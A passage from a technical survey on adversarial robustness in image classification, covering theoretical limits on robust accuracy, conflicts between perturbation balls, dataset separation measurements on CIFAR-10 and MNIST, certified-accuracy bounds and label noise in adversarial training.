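With three classes, a graph of pairs no longer contains all the necessary information. Take three examples, one from each class, whose balls overlap in every pair. If no input lies in all three balls, the only limits are that each pair of guaranteed probabilities adds up to at most 1. All three can then be 1/2. If some input does lie in all three balls, the probabilities at that input must add up to 1, so

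$$q_1+q_2+q_3\le 1.$$

When three equally weighted examples from different classes have balls that overlap in pairs, the best robust accuracy is 1/3 if all three balls share an input and 1/2 if they don't. Dai and colleagues therefore add hyperedges, which can connect more than two examples. For every set of examples from different classes whose balls share an input, the guaranteed probabilities of correct classification must add up to at most 1. These constraints are again necessary and sufficient, so the problem remains a linear program.

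For unequal weights, the best robust accuracy is the largest of p₁, p₂, p₃ and 1/2 if the balls overlap only in pairs. If all three balls share an input, it is the largest of p₁, p₂ and p₃. These expressions give the optimal accuracy, which is 1 minus the optimal loss, although Dai and colleagues print them as the loss. The shared input lowers the best accuracy only when every weight is below 1/2.

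In the ℓ2 norm, three balls can overlap in pairs without all sharing an input, but in the ℓ∞ norm they cannot. Three ℓ2 balls of radius ε share an input if a single ball of that radius can contain all three centres. If the centres form an equilateral triangle with side s, this requires s ≤ √3 ε, or about 1.73ε, while each pair overlaps up to s = 2ε. Between these values, the balls overlap only in pairs. In the ℓ∞ norm, each ball is a cube with sides parallel to the axes, so it covers an interval along each axis. If every pair of cubes overlaps, then so does every pair of intervals on each axis, which means the intervals on that axis all share a point. Taking one such point from each axis as a coordinate gives an input inside every cube.

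Randomisation raises robust accuracy when the balls around three examples with different labels overlap only in pairs. A fixed classifier has to choose one of two labels in each overlap, and it withstands the attack on an example only if it chooses that example's label in both of its overlaps. Any two of the examples share an overlap, so this can hold for only one of them, and robust accuracy is at most 1/3. A randomised classifier that picks each label with probability 1/2 in every overlap is right half the time on every example under attack. The attacker may know these probabilities but must choose the perturbation before the classifier draws its label. An attacker who could try repeatedly would eventually get a wrong answer on every example.

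The best fixed classifier is also harder to find with more classes. It corresponds to the conflict-free set of examples with the largest total weight, and finding that set in a general graph is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves all large cases efficiently. The linear program for randomised classifiers avoids this difficulty, but it can involve an enormous number of hyperedges.

### Cross-entropy and other losses

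García Trillos and García Trillos (2025), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions*, extended these results to other losses with any number of classes. They present earlier work as limited to the error rate, although Bhagoji and colleagues (2021) had already solved the two-class cross-entropy problem. For cross-entropy, only the objective changes, as in the two-class case. For three equally weighted examples, the minimum cross-entropy is ln 2, or 0.693, if the balls overlap only in pairs and ln 3, or 1.099, if all three share an input.

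The same paper describes a family of losses between the error rate and cross-entropy:

$$\ell_\alpha(q)=\frac{1-q^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha}.$$

This loss equals the error probability 1 − q at α = 0 and approaches the cross-entropy −log q as α approaches 1. In the graph with one A and two B examples, the optimal guaranteed probability for A is 1/(1 + 2^(1/α)). This is 1/3 for cross-entropy and 1/5 at α = 1/2, and it approaches 0 as α approaches 0. The loss therefore determines how low a probability the best classifier guarantees for an example that conflicts with many others.

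García Trillos and García Trillos tested their method on 200 MNIST images, 50 each of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9. At small radii, including overlaps of three balls rather than only two made little difference. In the ℓ∞ norm, the minimum loss rose in steps as the radius grew, because many distances between images cluster around the same values. Their solver did not converge for cross-entropy at large ℓ∞ radii, so those results are missing.

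### Small shifts in the data

The minimum error can change abruptly when an example moves slightly. Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, give an example with one point from each of three classes, at (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), each with weight 1/3. They measure distance as the sum of the absolute changes in the two coordinates and set ε = 1. All three balls contain the origin, so the minimum error is 2/3. If the third point moves left by any amount, its ball no longer touches the other two. A classifier can then always get that point right and has to get only one of the other two wrong, so the minimum error falls to 1/3.

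Kim and Kwon say that the best classifier for the original points must output 1/3 for each class at the origin. This is too strong, since always predicting the first class also gives an error of 2/3. The jump in the minimum error does not depend on this claim.

Moving a single example changes the minimum error by at most that example's weight, because a classifier can err on that example and keep its guarantees for all the others. This limit is 1/3 in the three-point case, but only 0.01 percentage points in a dataset of 10,000 equally weighted images. Shifting many images slightly at once could have a larger effect if many pairs are almost exactly 2ε apart. Pairs at exactly this distance are plausible in the ℓ∞ norm because colour values are whole numbers and, at a radius of 8/255, 2ε is exactly 16 steps.

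The jump comes from the attacker's hard limit, which allows moves up to ε without penalty and forbids longer ones. Kim and Kwon replace this limit with a penalty that rises smoothly with distance, such as (distance/ε)^r with r > 1. They prove that with this penalty, as a sample approaches the true distribution, a subsequence of the best classifiers for the sample converges to a best classifier for the distribution.

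They also bound the expected excess loss from using a finite sample. For data in d ≥ 3 dimensions, the bound shrinks like n^(−1/d), where n is the number of examples. For CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 dimensions per image and 50,000 training examples, this factor is about 0.996, so the bound has little practical use unless the images lie close to a set of much lower dimension.

### Bounds for image datasets

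Bhagoji et al. (2021) computed the minimum cross-entropy loss for classes 3 and 7 of three datasets, using 5,000 training images per class. These classes are the digits 3 and 7 in MNIST, dresses and sneakers in Fashion-MNIST, and cats and horses in CIFAR-10. With ℓ2 perturbations, the minimum loss stays at zero up to a radius of about 3.0 on MNIST and 4.0 on CIFAR-10. The usual ℓ2 radius for CIFAR-10 is only 0.5, so at that radius a sufficiently flexible classifier could bring the adversarial loss on all 10,000 cat and horse images as close to zero as desired.

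Trained networks fail to reach the minimum loss at radii well below the point where that minimum starts to rise. In the 2019 experiments of Bhagoji and colleagues, with 2,000 images per class, adversarial training on the same two CIFAR-10 classes stopped converging beyond a radius of 1.5. In 2021, they trained a network on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 1.0 and reached a training loss of zero, but the test loss was about 1 and robust test accuracy was only just above 50%. The network had fitted the balls around its training images, so conflicts between those balls cannot explain its failures on new images.

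The results for more classes are similar. Dai and colleagues computed the minimum error for the MNIST digits 1, 4 and 7, including triple overlaps:

| ℓ2 radius | Full training set | 1,000 training images per class | Test set, 1,000 images per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.45% | 0.20% | 0.25% |
| 2.5 | 2.60% | 1.93% | 1.49% |
| 3.0 | 10.98% | 8.77% | 7.73% |
| 3.5 | 25.87% | 22.83% | 21.81% |
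| 4.0 | not reported | 40.83% | 39.87% |

The full training set has a higher minimum error than the smaller samples because more images create more conflicts. A bound computed from a finite dataset can therefore be too low for the distribution it was drawn from, as Bhagoji and colleagues confirmed with artificial data. Training and test samples of equal size give similar results.

Dai and colleagues could not solve the complete problem for all ten classes, which would require every overlap of up to ten balls, so they computed lower and upper bounds on the minimum error. For the lower bound, they ignored the larger overlaps, which removes constraints and so cannot raise the computed minimum. For the upper bound, they adapted the Caro–Wei theorem. In its simplest form, this method puts the examples in random order and keeps each one that comes before all the examples it conflicts with. The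 kept examples never conflict with each other, so some fixed classifier is right on all of them, and their expected weight is an achievable robust accuracy. The two bounds nearly coincide at small radii and separate clearly only from a radius of about 3.0 on MNIST and 4.5 on CIFAR-10.

Triple and quadruple overlaps mattered very little. At a radius of 3 on CIFAR-10, the researchers counted about 3 million triples and 10 million quadruples, but including them did not change the bound. A triple overlap changes the optimum only when the three guaranteed probabilities would otherwise add up to more than 1, for instance if all three are 1/2, and this happens for few examples. At a radius of 4, the extra constraints also lengthened the calculation from 188 seconds with pairs alone to almost three hours with triples and more than a day with quadruples.

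A few pairs of classes account for most of the conflicts. On MNIST at a radius of 3, the minimum error is highest for 4 against 9 and 7 against 9. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 4, the worst pair is bird and deer, followed by frog paired with either one.

Networks do much worse than these bounds. Dai and colleagues trained a large network with TRADES on CIFAR-10 planes, birds and ships. Its training error under attack stayed around 60% at a radius where the minimum is close to zero. Random guessing among three classes would give 67%. Wider networks helped a little at a radius of 1 and made almost no difference at larger radii.

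Networks with mathematically proven robustness also have errors far above the minimum. The best one that Dai and colleagues found for CIFAR-10 had an error of 60% at a radius of 1.0 and 80% at 2.0, while the minimum is zero at both. This rules out label conflicts between training images as the main cause at these radii. The network may be too inflexible, training may fail to find good weights, or the solution may not carry over to new images, and these comparisons don't separate those causes.

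### Optimal probabilities as training labels

At larger radii, where conflicts force a loss, the optimal guaranteed probabilities could serve as soft labels. In the graph with one A and two B examples, all three would get a label with 1/3 for A and 2/3 for B, which favours the wrong class for the A example. To avoid such noise, Bhagoji and colleagues set a lower limit on the probability of the correct class and call the result clipped soft labels.

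They tested these labels on the two Fashion-MNIST classes at large ℓ2 radii. The table shows cross-entropy loss under attack, and the last row gives the lowest loss any classifier can reach on the training set.

| Labels | Training, ε = 4.6 | Test, ε = 4.6 | Training, ε = 5.0 | Test, ε = 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 0.349 | 0.348 | 0.451 | 0.451 |
| Clipped soft | 0.326 | 0.331 | 0.419 | 0.420 |
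| Optimum | 0.305 | – | 0.401 | – |

The soft labels close about half of the gap between the training loss and its minimum at ε = 4.6, and nearly two-thirds at ε = 5.0. They lower the test loss by almost as much as the training loss. This is good evidence that one-hot labels make training harder when many balls overlap. On MNIST, the soft labels also reduced the error rate for a range of radii.

Changing the network had an even larger effect. With one-hot labels at ε = 5.0, the ResNet-18 in the table has a training loss of 0.451, a ResNet-101 has 0.422 and a ResNet-50 has 0.387. The last value is below the theoretical minimum of 0.401, and the paper does not explain why. One possible reason is that AutoAttack searches for misclassifications and may miss the perturbation with the highest loss. In that case, the measured losses are too low by unknown amounts, and small differences between methods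 are less reliable than they look.

The method also has little benefit at standard radii. If an example has no conflicts, its optimal guaranteed probability is 1, and its soft label is identical to the one-hot label. For the CIFAR-10 cats and horses, no example has a conflict at a radius of 0.5, so training would not change.

Even with many conflicts, a single soft label per example only roughly approximates the optimal solution. The optimal probability is a minimum over the whole ball, and the classifier may be much more confident away from the overlaps. Using that minimum as the label trains the classifier toward the same reduced confidence everywhere in the ball, including at the unperturbed image.

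### Adversarial pruning

Adversarial pruning deletes training examples, rather than changing their labels, until no conflicts remain, then trains a classifier on the rest. Dai and colleagues credit the method to a 2020 paper by Yang and colleagues, who used it for non-parametric classifiers such as nearest-neighbour methods, which classify an input by comparing it with stored training examples.

The smallest deletion is the set of examples with the lowest total weight that touches every edge. In the graph with one A and two B examples, that set is A alone. A classifier that is then correct throughout the balls of B₁ and B₂ has a robust error of 1/3 on the original three examples, which is the minimum. For two classes, deleting the smallest set and fitting the remaining examples perfectly always reaches the minimum error, and matching algorithms quickly find which examples to delete. With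 three or more classes, finding the smallest deletion is NP-hard, and the resulting classifier can have a higher robust error than a randomised one.

Pruning removes the contradiction from the training loss, but it also removes any useful information in the deleted images. If A's ball overlaps the others but doesn't contain their centres, a classifier could still label the unperturbed A correctly, but after pruning no term in the training loss depends on A's label. When there are no conflicts, pruning deletes nothing and training is unchanged.

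Dai and colleagues tried a similar approach with neural networks. They dropped every CIFAR-10 training example whose optimal guaranteed probability was below 1 at a radius of 3, reasoning that even the best classifier cannot be fully right on such examples. On the entire training set, including the dropped images, the error under attack was 64% for the network trained on the reduced set and 57% for the network trained on everything.

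## Whether the balls overlap in real data

Balaji and colleagues argue that CIFAR-10 balls overlap at 8/255, while *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* reports disjoint balls in four datasets. The paper's measurements are conclusive for the images in those datasets, but they are much weaker evidence about images outside them.

### Distances between differently labelled images

For each training and test image, the researchers searched the whole training set for the nearest image with a different label. The table gives the smallest distances in the ℓ∞ norm, on the 0-to-1 pixel scale. SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet has nine classes drawn from ImageNet. The last column is half the smallest training distance, the radius at which balls around two training images with different labels first touch.

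| Dataset | Radius ε | 2ε | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Radius at which training balls first touch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

The two closest CIFAR-10 training images with different labels are 0.212 apart, which means they differ by 54 of 255 colour steps in at least one colour value. Their balls first touch at a radius of 27/255, more than three times the standard radius, and neither ball contains the other image until the radius reaches 54/255. Most images are much further from the nearest training image with a different label, at an average distance of 0.479, or 122 steps. SVHN has the smallest minimum distance, 24 steps, so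 differently labelled balls first touch there at a radius of 12/255.

Two of the radii in the table are smaller than those in common use, but the balls are also disjoint at the larger values. Mądry and colleagues attacked MNIST with a radius of 0.3, which makes 2ε 0.6, below the smallest distance of 0.737. On ImageNet, the standard radius of 4/255 makes 2ε about 0.031, and the smallest distance is 0.180.

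The distances exclude a few faulty images. In SVHN, one picture appears twice, labelled once as a 1 and once as a 5, and a very noisy image lies close to one with a different label. In Restricted ImageNet, three pictures appear twice, labelled once as a cat and once as a dog, and two more images are very noisy. Identical pictures with different labels conflict at every radius, but these conflicts have almost no effect. Removing three of the 73,257 SVHN training images leaves no overlap at 8/255, so the conflicts raise the minimum error by at most 0.004%.

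The measurements use the images as stored, but networks usually train on altered copies. The CIFAR-10 networks in the same paper were trained on randomly shifted and mirrored versions of each photograph, and a shifted cat image could be closer to a dog image than the original was. The table also omits CIFAR-100 and the full set of 1,000 ImageNet classes, many of which look alike. In Bunzel's comparison, clean accuracy fell more on those two datasets than on CIFAR-10.

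The ℓ∞ distances do not rule out overlap in the ℓ2 norm. At the usual ℓ2 radius of 0.5, the balls around two CIFAR-10 images are separate only if the images are more than 1 apart, and an ℓ∞ distance of 0.212 guarantees only an ℓ2 distance of 0.212. Bhagoji and colleagues give ℓ2 bounds for some pairs of classes. For cats and horses, the minimum loss starts to rise at a radius of about 4.0, which corresponds to a distance of about 8. The first overlaps may occur at a somewhat smaller radius, though still well above 0.5, because one overlapping pair among 10,000 images raises the minimum loss by only 0.00014, too little to see on a plot. The pattern is similar for cars and trucks and for birds and ships, although the exact values differ.

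### Random labels pass the same test

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* also repeats the measurement after giving every image a random label. For CIFAR-10, the smallest distance between differently labelled training images drops from 0.212 to 0.125, and the smallest distance from a test image to a differently labelled training image drops from 0.220 to 0.098. Both remain above 0.062, so balls of radius 8/255 with different labels are still disjoint. The same is true of MNIST at a radius of 0.1, where the two distances are 0.231 and 0.290. With random labels, differently labelled balls overlap only in SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, the latter because it contains duplicate images.

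If a dataset has disjoint balls but random labels, a flexible enough network could fit its training set robustly. With ten classes, the network's clean and robust accuracy on new images would still both be about 10%, because no classifier can predict random labels better than chance. Disjoint balls around the available images therefore don't guarantee better-than-chance accuracy on unseen ones.

The paper takes the comparison as evidence that real classes are better separated than random groups. The smallest distances support this, but the typical ones hardly do. For CIFAR-10, the average distance from a training image to its nearest differently labelled neighbour is 0.479 with the true labels and 0.476 with random ones. The ℓ∞ distance between two images is the largest difference in any one colour value, and even two photographs of dogs almost always differ greatly in at least one value.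 A photograph of a dog and one of a cat are therefore far apart mostly because they are different photographs.

This weakens the inference from the measurements to what classifiers can achieve. The paper proves that an accurate and robust classifier exists for any distribution whose classes are far enough apart, and it predicts that high accuracy and robustness are possible on the existing test sets because no test image is close to a training image of another class. A function that labels every one of these test images correctly throughout its ball does exist, but such a function also exists for the randomly labelled CIFAR-10, where nobody could find it from the training images alone.

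### Why a finite sample understates overlap

A simple model shows how large the difference between a sample and its distribution can be. Suppose that dogs and cats each follow a normal distribution in d dimensions, with a standard deviation of σ in every direction, and that each class average lies at a distance m from the midpoint between them. The best classifier under an ℓ2 attack divides the space halfway between the averages. The strongest attack moves each example by ε straight towards the other class, so it succeeds on every example that starts less than ε from the boundary or on the wrong side of it. An example's distance to the boundary is normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation σ, which gives

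$$\text{minimum error} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon-m}{\sigma}\right),$$

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. With m = 2 and σ = 1, the error is 2.3% without an attack and 15.9% at ε = 1. Only one direction matters, so the number of dimensions has no effect.

The distance between a sampled dog and a sampled cat, on the other hand, depends on every direction. Its average square is 4m² + 2dσ², which produces the following typical distances:

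| Dimensions | Lowest possible error at ε = 1 | Typical distance between a dog and a cat |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.9% | 4.5 |
| 100 | 15.9% | 14.7 |
| 3,072 | 15.9% | 78.5 |

Balls of radius 1 overlap only if their centres are at most 2 apart. In two dimensions, about one pair in twenty is that close, so a moderately large sample contains many conflicts. In 100 dimensions, even the closest pair among 5,000 dogs and 5,000 cats is likely to be more than 9 apart. The sample then has no conflicts and a minimum error of zero, although every classifier fails on at least 15.9% of the distribution.

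Bhagoji and colleagues ran this comparison for cross-entropy loss. They used two normal distributions with the same covariance and opposite means, and drew the variance in each direction at random between 0 and 1. They could derive the exact minimum loss because the best classifier is linear and the best attack shifts each class by a fixed amount. They then compared it with the minimum loss for samples of various sizes. In two dimensions the gap was small. In 100 dimensions the samples had no conflicts at small radii, even though the distributions themselves overlapped. They conclude that the gap grows with dimension and that bounds from small samples should be interpreted with care.

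CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions, but they do not spread out over all of them as the normal distributions do, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours. The gap for real images is therefore probably smaller than in the last row of the table, though by an unknown amount.

A larger sample also has more conflicts per image. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of images, and Bhagoji and colleagues found that the share of pairs whose balls overlap hardly changes with sample size. As a hypothetical example, each differently labelled pair might have a one-in-ten-billion chance of overlapping at 8/255, which the CIFAR-10 measurements do not rule out. CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images form about 1.1 billion such pairs, so the dataset would most likely contain no overlap. The 300 million synthetic images in the training data of Bartoldson and colleagues form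 about 40 quadrillion such pairs, and the same chance would produce about 4 million overlaps, involving up to 2.7% of the images.

The distinction between samples and distributions also matters to a dispute over whether the loss of accuracy is inevitable. Tsipras and colleagues constructed a distribution in which any classifier with high clean accuracy must have low robust accuracy. One feature equals the class label apart from occasional flips. Each other feature is a weak signal, normally distributed with mean r for one class and −r for the other. The result requires an attacker who can change every feature by at least 2r. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, however, argues that examples from different classes in real datasets are separated by far more than the usual radii, and concludes that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification.

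The objection compares two different quantities. In the construction, r describes the averages of a single feature, while the measured separation is a distance between individual images. Suppose there are 1,000 weak features with r = 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. Two examples of different classes typically differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, so their ℓ∞ balls at ε = 0.2 are disjoint. But an attacker with that radius can still shift the average of every weak feature to that of the other class, which is enough for the theorem to apply. A sample from this distribution would therefore pass the separation test by a wide margin, and the trade-off would still exist. Measuring distances between photographs cannot establish whether photographs resemble the construction.

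Measuring separation for the full distribution may not be feasible. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) starts from a theorem that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class fits into a volume that shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. A stronger condition, which guarantees that a robust classifier exists, also requires the classes to be separated, but the researchers call it generally intractable to check for real images.

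They could test the weaker condition by fitting a box around each class and measuring its volume as e^(−λn), where n is the number of colour values per image. For photographs of vegetable seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 by 96, so the classes occupy tiny volumes. However, the box around all classes together shrank similarly, with λ rising from 0.43 to 2.31, so much of the effect may come from how photographs look in general. Small volumes also don't rule out overlap, because two very thin boxes can still cross.

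The same researchers found that attacks need smaller changes per pixel at higher resolution. For one adversarially trained network, the mean squared change needed to fool it on 90% of seed photographs fell about thirtyfold between 64 by 64 and 400 by 400 pixels. But the larger pictures have 39 times as many values, so the ℓ2 size of the perturbation rose only slightly, from about 2.9 to 3.2. Neither measurement shows whether the balls of different classes overlap.

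### A Bayes-error bound on certified accuracy

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, try to estimate the overlap for the distribution itself. They are interested in certified accuracy, the share of test examples for which a proof shows that the classifier is correct throughout the ball. Unlike accuracy under an attack, it can never exceed true robust accuracy. Their calculation has four steps:

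1. Estimate how likely each input is under each class. For image datasets, they use kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump on every training image and adds the bumps up.
2. Blur each class by spreading every example evenly over its perturbation ball. This is a convolution of the class distribution with the ball.
3. Find the most likely class at each input after blurring, which defines a decision boundary.
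4. Count everything within ε of that boundary as an error. Elsewhere, count only the share that does not belong to the most likely class.

In symbols, with q for the blurred distribution and K for the strip along the boundary, the estimated minimum error is

$$\zeta=\int_{K} q(x)\,dx+\int_{\text{outside }K}\Big(1-\max_k q(k\mid x)\Big)\,q(x)\,dx.$$

Suppose dogs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on a line, cats are spread evenly between 1 and 2, both are equally common, and ε = 0.1. Blurring mixes the classes between 0.9 and 1.1, with the boundary at 1. The strip K is this region and contains 10% of the examples, so ζ = 10%. This value is correct because every dog above 0.8 can be paired with the cat 0.2 to its right, their balls touch, and a classifier has to fail on one member of each pair.

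Zhang and Sun also prove that blurring can never lower the Bayes error. After blurring, the best guess at any input must use one class for the whole neighbourhood, while the original distribution allowed a separate best guess at each point. On Moons, an artificial two-dimensional dataset of two interlocking crescents, the Bayes error rose from 8.54% to 9.24% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.15. The full formula limits certified accuracy there to 85.72%, and a trained network reached 84.24%. The density of Moons is known exactly, and the bound looks plausible.

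For CIFAR-10, they calculate a maximum accuracy of 67.49% at an ℓ∞ radius of only 2/255. If this were right, every classifier would fail on almost a third of CIFAR-10 images at a quarter of the standard radius. They compare it with 62.84%, the best certified accuracy they list for 2023, and treat the gap as the room for improvement.

The image bound depends heavily on the first step. The nearest differently labelled training images are 54/255 apart, which is 27 times the radius of 2/255. If the bumps were narrow, the estimated classes would not meet and the bound would be 100%. The estimated overlap must therefore come from the width of the bumps, which determines the guess about what lies between images. With 50,000 training images in 3,072 dimensions, the data do little to constrain that guess.

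The formula is an approximation rather than a strict bound, because it can also exceed the true minimum error when the densities are known. If the cats in the line example start at 1.25 instead of 1, the classes are 0.25 apart. Balls of radius 0.1 overlap only when their centers are within 0.2 of each other, so there are no conflicts and the true minimum error is zero, but the formula gives about 0.6%. Its second step spreads the examples by ε, and its fourth step counts the spread-out examples near the boundary, so it gives a nonzero error for classes up to 3ε apart, when the correct limit is 2ε.

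Published classifiers have in fact exceeded it, with a technique called randomized smoothing. A smoothed classifier adds random normal noise to an image many times and outputs the most common prediction. If the leading class has probability p_A under noise of standard deviation σ, and the runner-up has probability p_B, the output cannot change within an ℓ2 radius of

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

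For σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, this radius is about 0.58. An ℓ∞ perturbation of 2/255 on a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 norm of at most √3072 × 2/255 ≈ 0.435, so a certified ℓ2 radius of 0.435 or more also covers the ℓ∞ ball of radius 2/255.

With this conversion, *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) certified 68.2% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set at 2/255, above the 67.49% limit proposed five years later. The 0.7-point difference could be chance, since the standard error for 10,000 test images is about 0.5 points. *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) exceeds the limit by about 3 points, with 70.7% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, which more than covers the ℓ∞ ball. Its classifier picks the class label that best helps an image-generating model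 remove noise from the image, and its clean accuracy is 91.2%.

Smoothing certificates rely on random sampling, so each has a small chance of being wrong, 0.1% in the work of Salman and colleagues. Zhang and Sun's list of earlier results includes only methods with deterministic proofs, but their formula is supposed to apply to every classifier, so smoothed ones are a fair test of it. The network by Bartoldson and colleagues is 73.71% accurate under attack at 8/255, where the limit would have to be even lower, although accuracy under attack may overstate true robustness.

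Zhang and Sun's estimates of the ordinary Bayes error, between 3.1% and 5.2% for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, raise a similar problem. The best normally trained CIFAR-10 classifier in Bunzel's comparison has an error of 0.5%, which would be practically impossible if the Bayes error were above 3%. Either the estimate is too high, or it describes a different kind of label uncertainty from the one in the benchmark's recorded labels.

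### What people see in perturbed images

A ball can also contain an image that people would put in another class, even if no such image is in the dataset. Checking this requires people to label perturbed images. Tramèr and colleagues did this with MNIST digits, which they altered within ℓ∞ radii of up to 0.4. In many cases people read a different digit, while classifiers with proven robustness at that radius wrongly kept their original prediction. At 0.4, an attacker can raise a black background to 0.4 and lower a white stroke to 0.6, leaving little of the original contrast. Some training balls also overlap at this radius, since the first ones touch at 0.369.

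The overlap argument is harder to make for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, because the perturbations are much smaller and the training balls are far apart. Bartoldson and colleagues ran a small study with the AutoAttack images that had fooled their best network. They estimate that people would label only about 90% of attacked test images correctly, and they attribute the errors to images that no longer fit their original labels. Their separate projections of how robustness improves with model size and data also level off near 90%.

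This network fails on about 26% of test images under attack. If people fail on 10%, label-changing perturbations could account for at most two-fifths of the network's failures. The estimate is rough because the study was small and the images came from attacks on a single network. An attack has to change the content of a picture more to fool a very robust network than an ordinary one, so a random point in the same ball would probably mislead people much less often.

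Some images are ambiguous before any attack. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy*, cite CIFAR-10H, a set of new human annotations in which more than a third of the images received uncertain labels. They attribute such uncertainty to information lost when an image is captured or compressed. If some people call a blurred animal a cat and others call it a dog, both labels are defensible even at a perturbation radius of zero.

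However, human disagreement about an image does not translate directly into classification errors. If 95 of 100 people say "cat" and five say "dog", a classifier that answers "cat" will match most of their labels. In their first paper, Zhang and Sun also consider a stricter definition of robustness that counts any input with an uncertain label as a complete failure. Under that definition, every classifier would fail on the ambiguous third of CIFAR-10H, even though ordinary networks predict the benchmark's own labels almost perfectly.

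The same follow-up paper also relaxes the requirement by allowing a classifier to be wrong on a small share κ of each ball, which standard adversarial training does not allow. The paper proves that the highest achievable accuracy rises with κ. The tolerance matters for overlap because the region two balls share can be a tiny part of both.

### Which claims contradict each other

Balaji and colleagues' example of a bird whose ball contains deer does not occur with CIFAR-10 test images. A deer inside the ball would have to be within 8 colour steps of the bird in every value, but the closest test image to any differently labelled training image is 56 steps away. The ball could still contain deer photographs that nobody has collected, which the measurements cannot test.

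The certified accuracy of 70.7% also contradicts the proposed limit of 67.49%, at least if the test images represent the distribution. The certificates are the stronger evidence because they come from proofs about particular classifiers, while the limit rests on a guessed density. Zhang and Sun's more general reply to the separation measurements still holds. They argue that well-separated datasets do not remove the uncertainty that comes from lost information. A photograph can be ambiguous even if the dataset contains no similar photograph with another label.

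The human study and the separation measurements are also compatible. Two CIFAR-10 photographs that are 54 steps apart have a range of intermediate images between them, and somewhere in that range people stop seeing the first class. This may happen within 8 steps if the first photograph was already barely recognisable. It can happen without a second training image nearby. The training loss then contains no conflict because the whole ball has one label, even though that label is wrong for part of the ball.

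## Labels that no longer fit the perturbed image

A perturbed image keeps the original image's label, which can stop fitting well before the image shows a different class. Suppose 95 of 100 people call a blurred photograph a dog and five call it a cat. After a small perturbation, 85 call it a dog and 15 call it a cat. "Dog" is still the best single answer, but the one-hot label sets its target probability at 100%. This mismatch can occur even if the training set contains no similar cat.

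A flexible enough network can still bring the training loss close to zero when labels no longer fit the perturbed images. Any harm from this mismatch therefore appears on new images, where the network may make confident predictions that aren't justified.

Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, blame the mismatch between labels and perturbed images for robust overfitting, in which robust test accuracy falls late in training while robust training accuracy keeps rising. In one of their CIFAR-10 experiments, robust test accuracy peaked at 47.35% and ended at 41.42%.

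### How a perturbation creates label noise

Dong and colleagues treat an image's true label as a random draw, as if someone picked one of 100 people at random and asked what the image shows. Label noise is the share of training examples whose assigned label differs from the true one. They assume the original dataset has no label noise. Perturbing an image changes the probabilities from which its true label is drawn, but the assigned label stays the same.

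Of 1,000 photographs like the blurred dog, about 950 have the label "dog", and their perturbed versions inherit it. If people labelled the perturbed versions again, only about 850 would get that label, so at least about 100 inherited labels are wrong. In general, the share of wrong labels is at least the total variation distance between the original and new label probabilities, which is half the sum of their absolute differences. In this example, the distance is (0.10 + 0.10)/2 = 0.10.

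For a training set of N examples, the paper proves that with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\text{label noise} \;\ge\; \frac{\varepsilon\,\sigma_m\,(1-q)}{2L}\;-\;\frac{\sigma_M\,\varepsilon^2}{4}\;-\;\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

The data quality q is the average true probability of the assigned label on the unperturbed images. L limits how fast that probability can change between inputs, and σ_m and σ_M are the smallest and largest curvatures of that probability within the ball. The last term accounts for random variation and is only about 0.006 for 50,000 images and δ = 0.05.

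At small radii, the main term grows in proportion to ε and to 1 − q, the average doubt about the unperturbed images. If nobody doubts any label, q is 1 and the theorem doesn't guarantee any noise. Because of the ε² term, the bound peaks at ε = (1 − q)σ_m/(Lσ_M) and then falls, so it doesn't prove that the noise keeps growing at larger radii.

The proof also requires σ_m to be above zero, so the true probability must curve in all 3,072 directions of a CIFAR-10 image. This is doubtful for photographs, since changing a few background pixels rarely affects what people see. If σ_m is close to zero, so is the guaranteed noise.

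The analysis so far applies to an attacker who knows the true probabilities. To extend it to real attacks, Dong and colleagues show that an adversarially trained network's probabilities come close to the true ones, but this guarantee is useful only if many training images share a ball. Two images fit into one ball of radius 8/255 only if they are within 16 colour steps of each other, and hardly any two CIFAR-10 images are. The guarantee then allows an error above 1, which is more than any two sets of probabilities can differ. Larger balls hold more images but add an error that grows with their size. The theory explains how label noise could arise, but experiments are needed to show whether it matters for CIFAR-10.

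### Evidence from robust overfitting

In one experiment, Dong and colleagues perturbed 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, using an attack on a trained robust network, and then trained a new network on these fixed images in the ordinary way. The test error rose late in training when the perturbations were 16/255, but not when the images were unperturbed. Random Gaussian noise caused no such overfitting, even at a radius of 80/255, which they chose to make the test error comparable.

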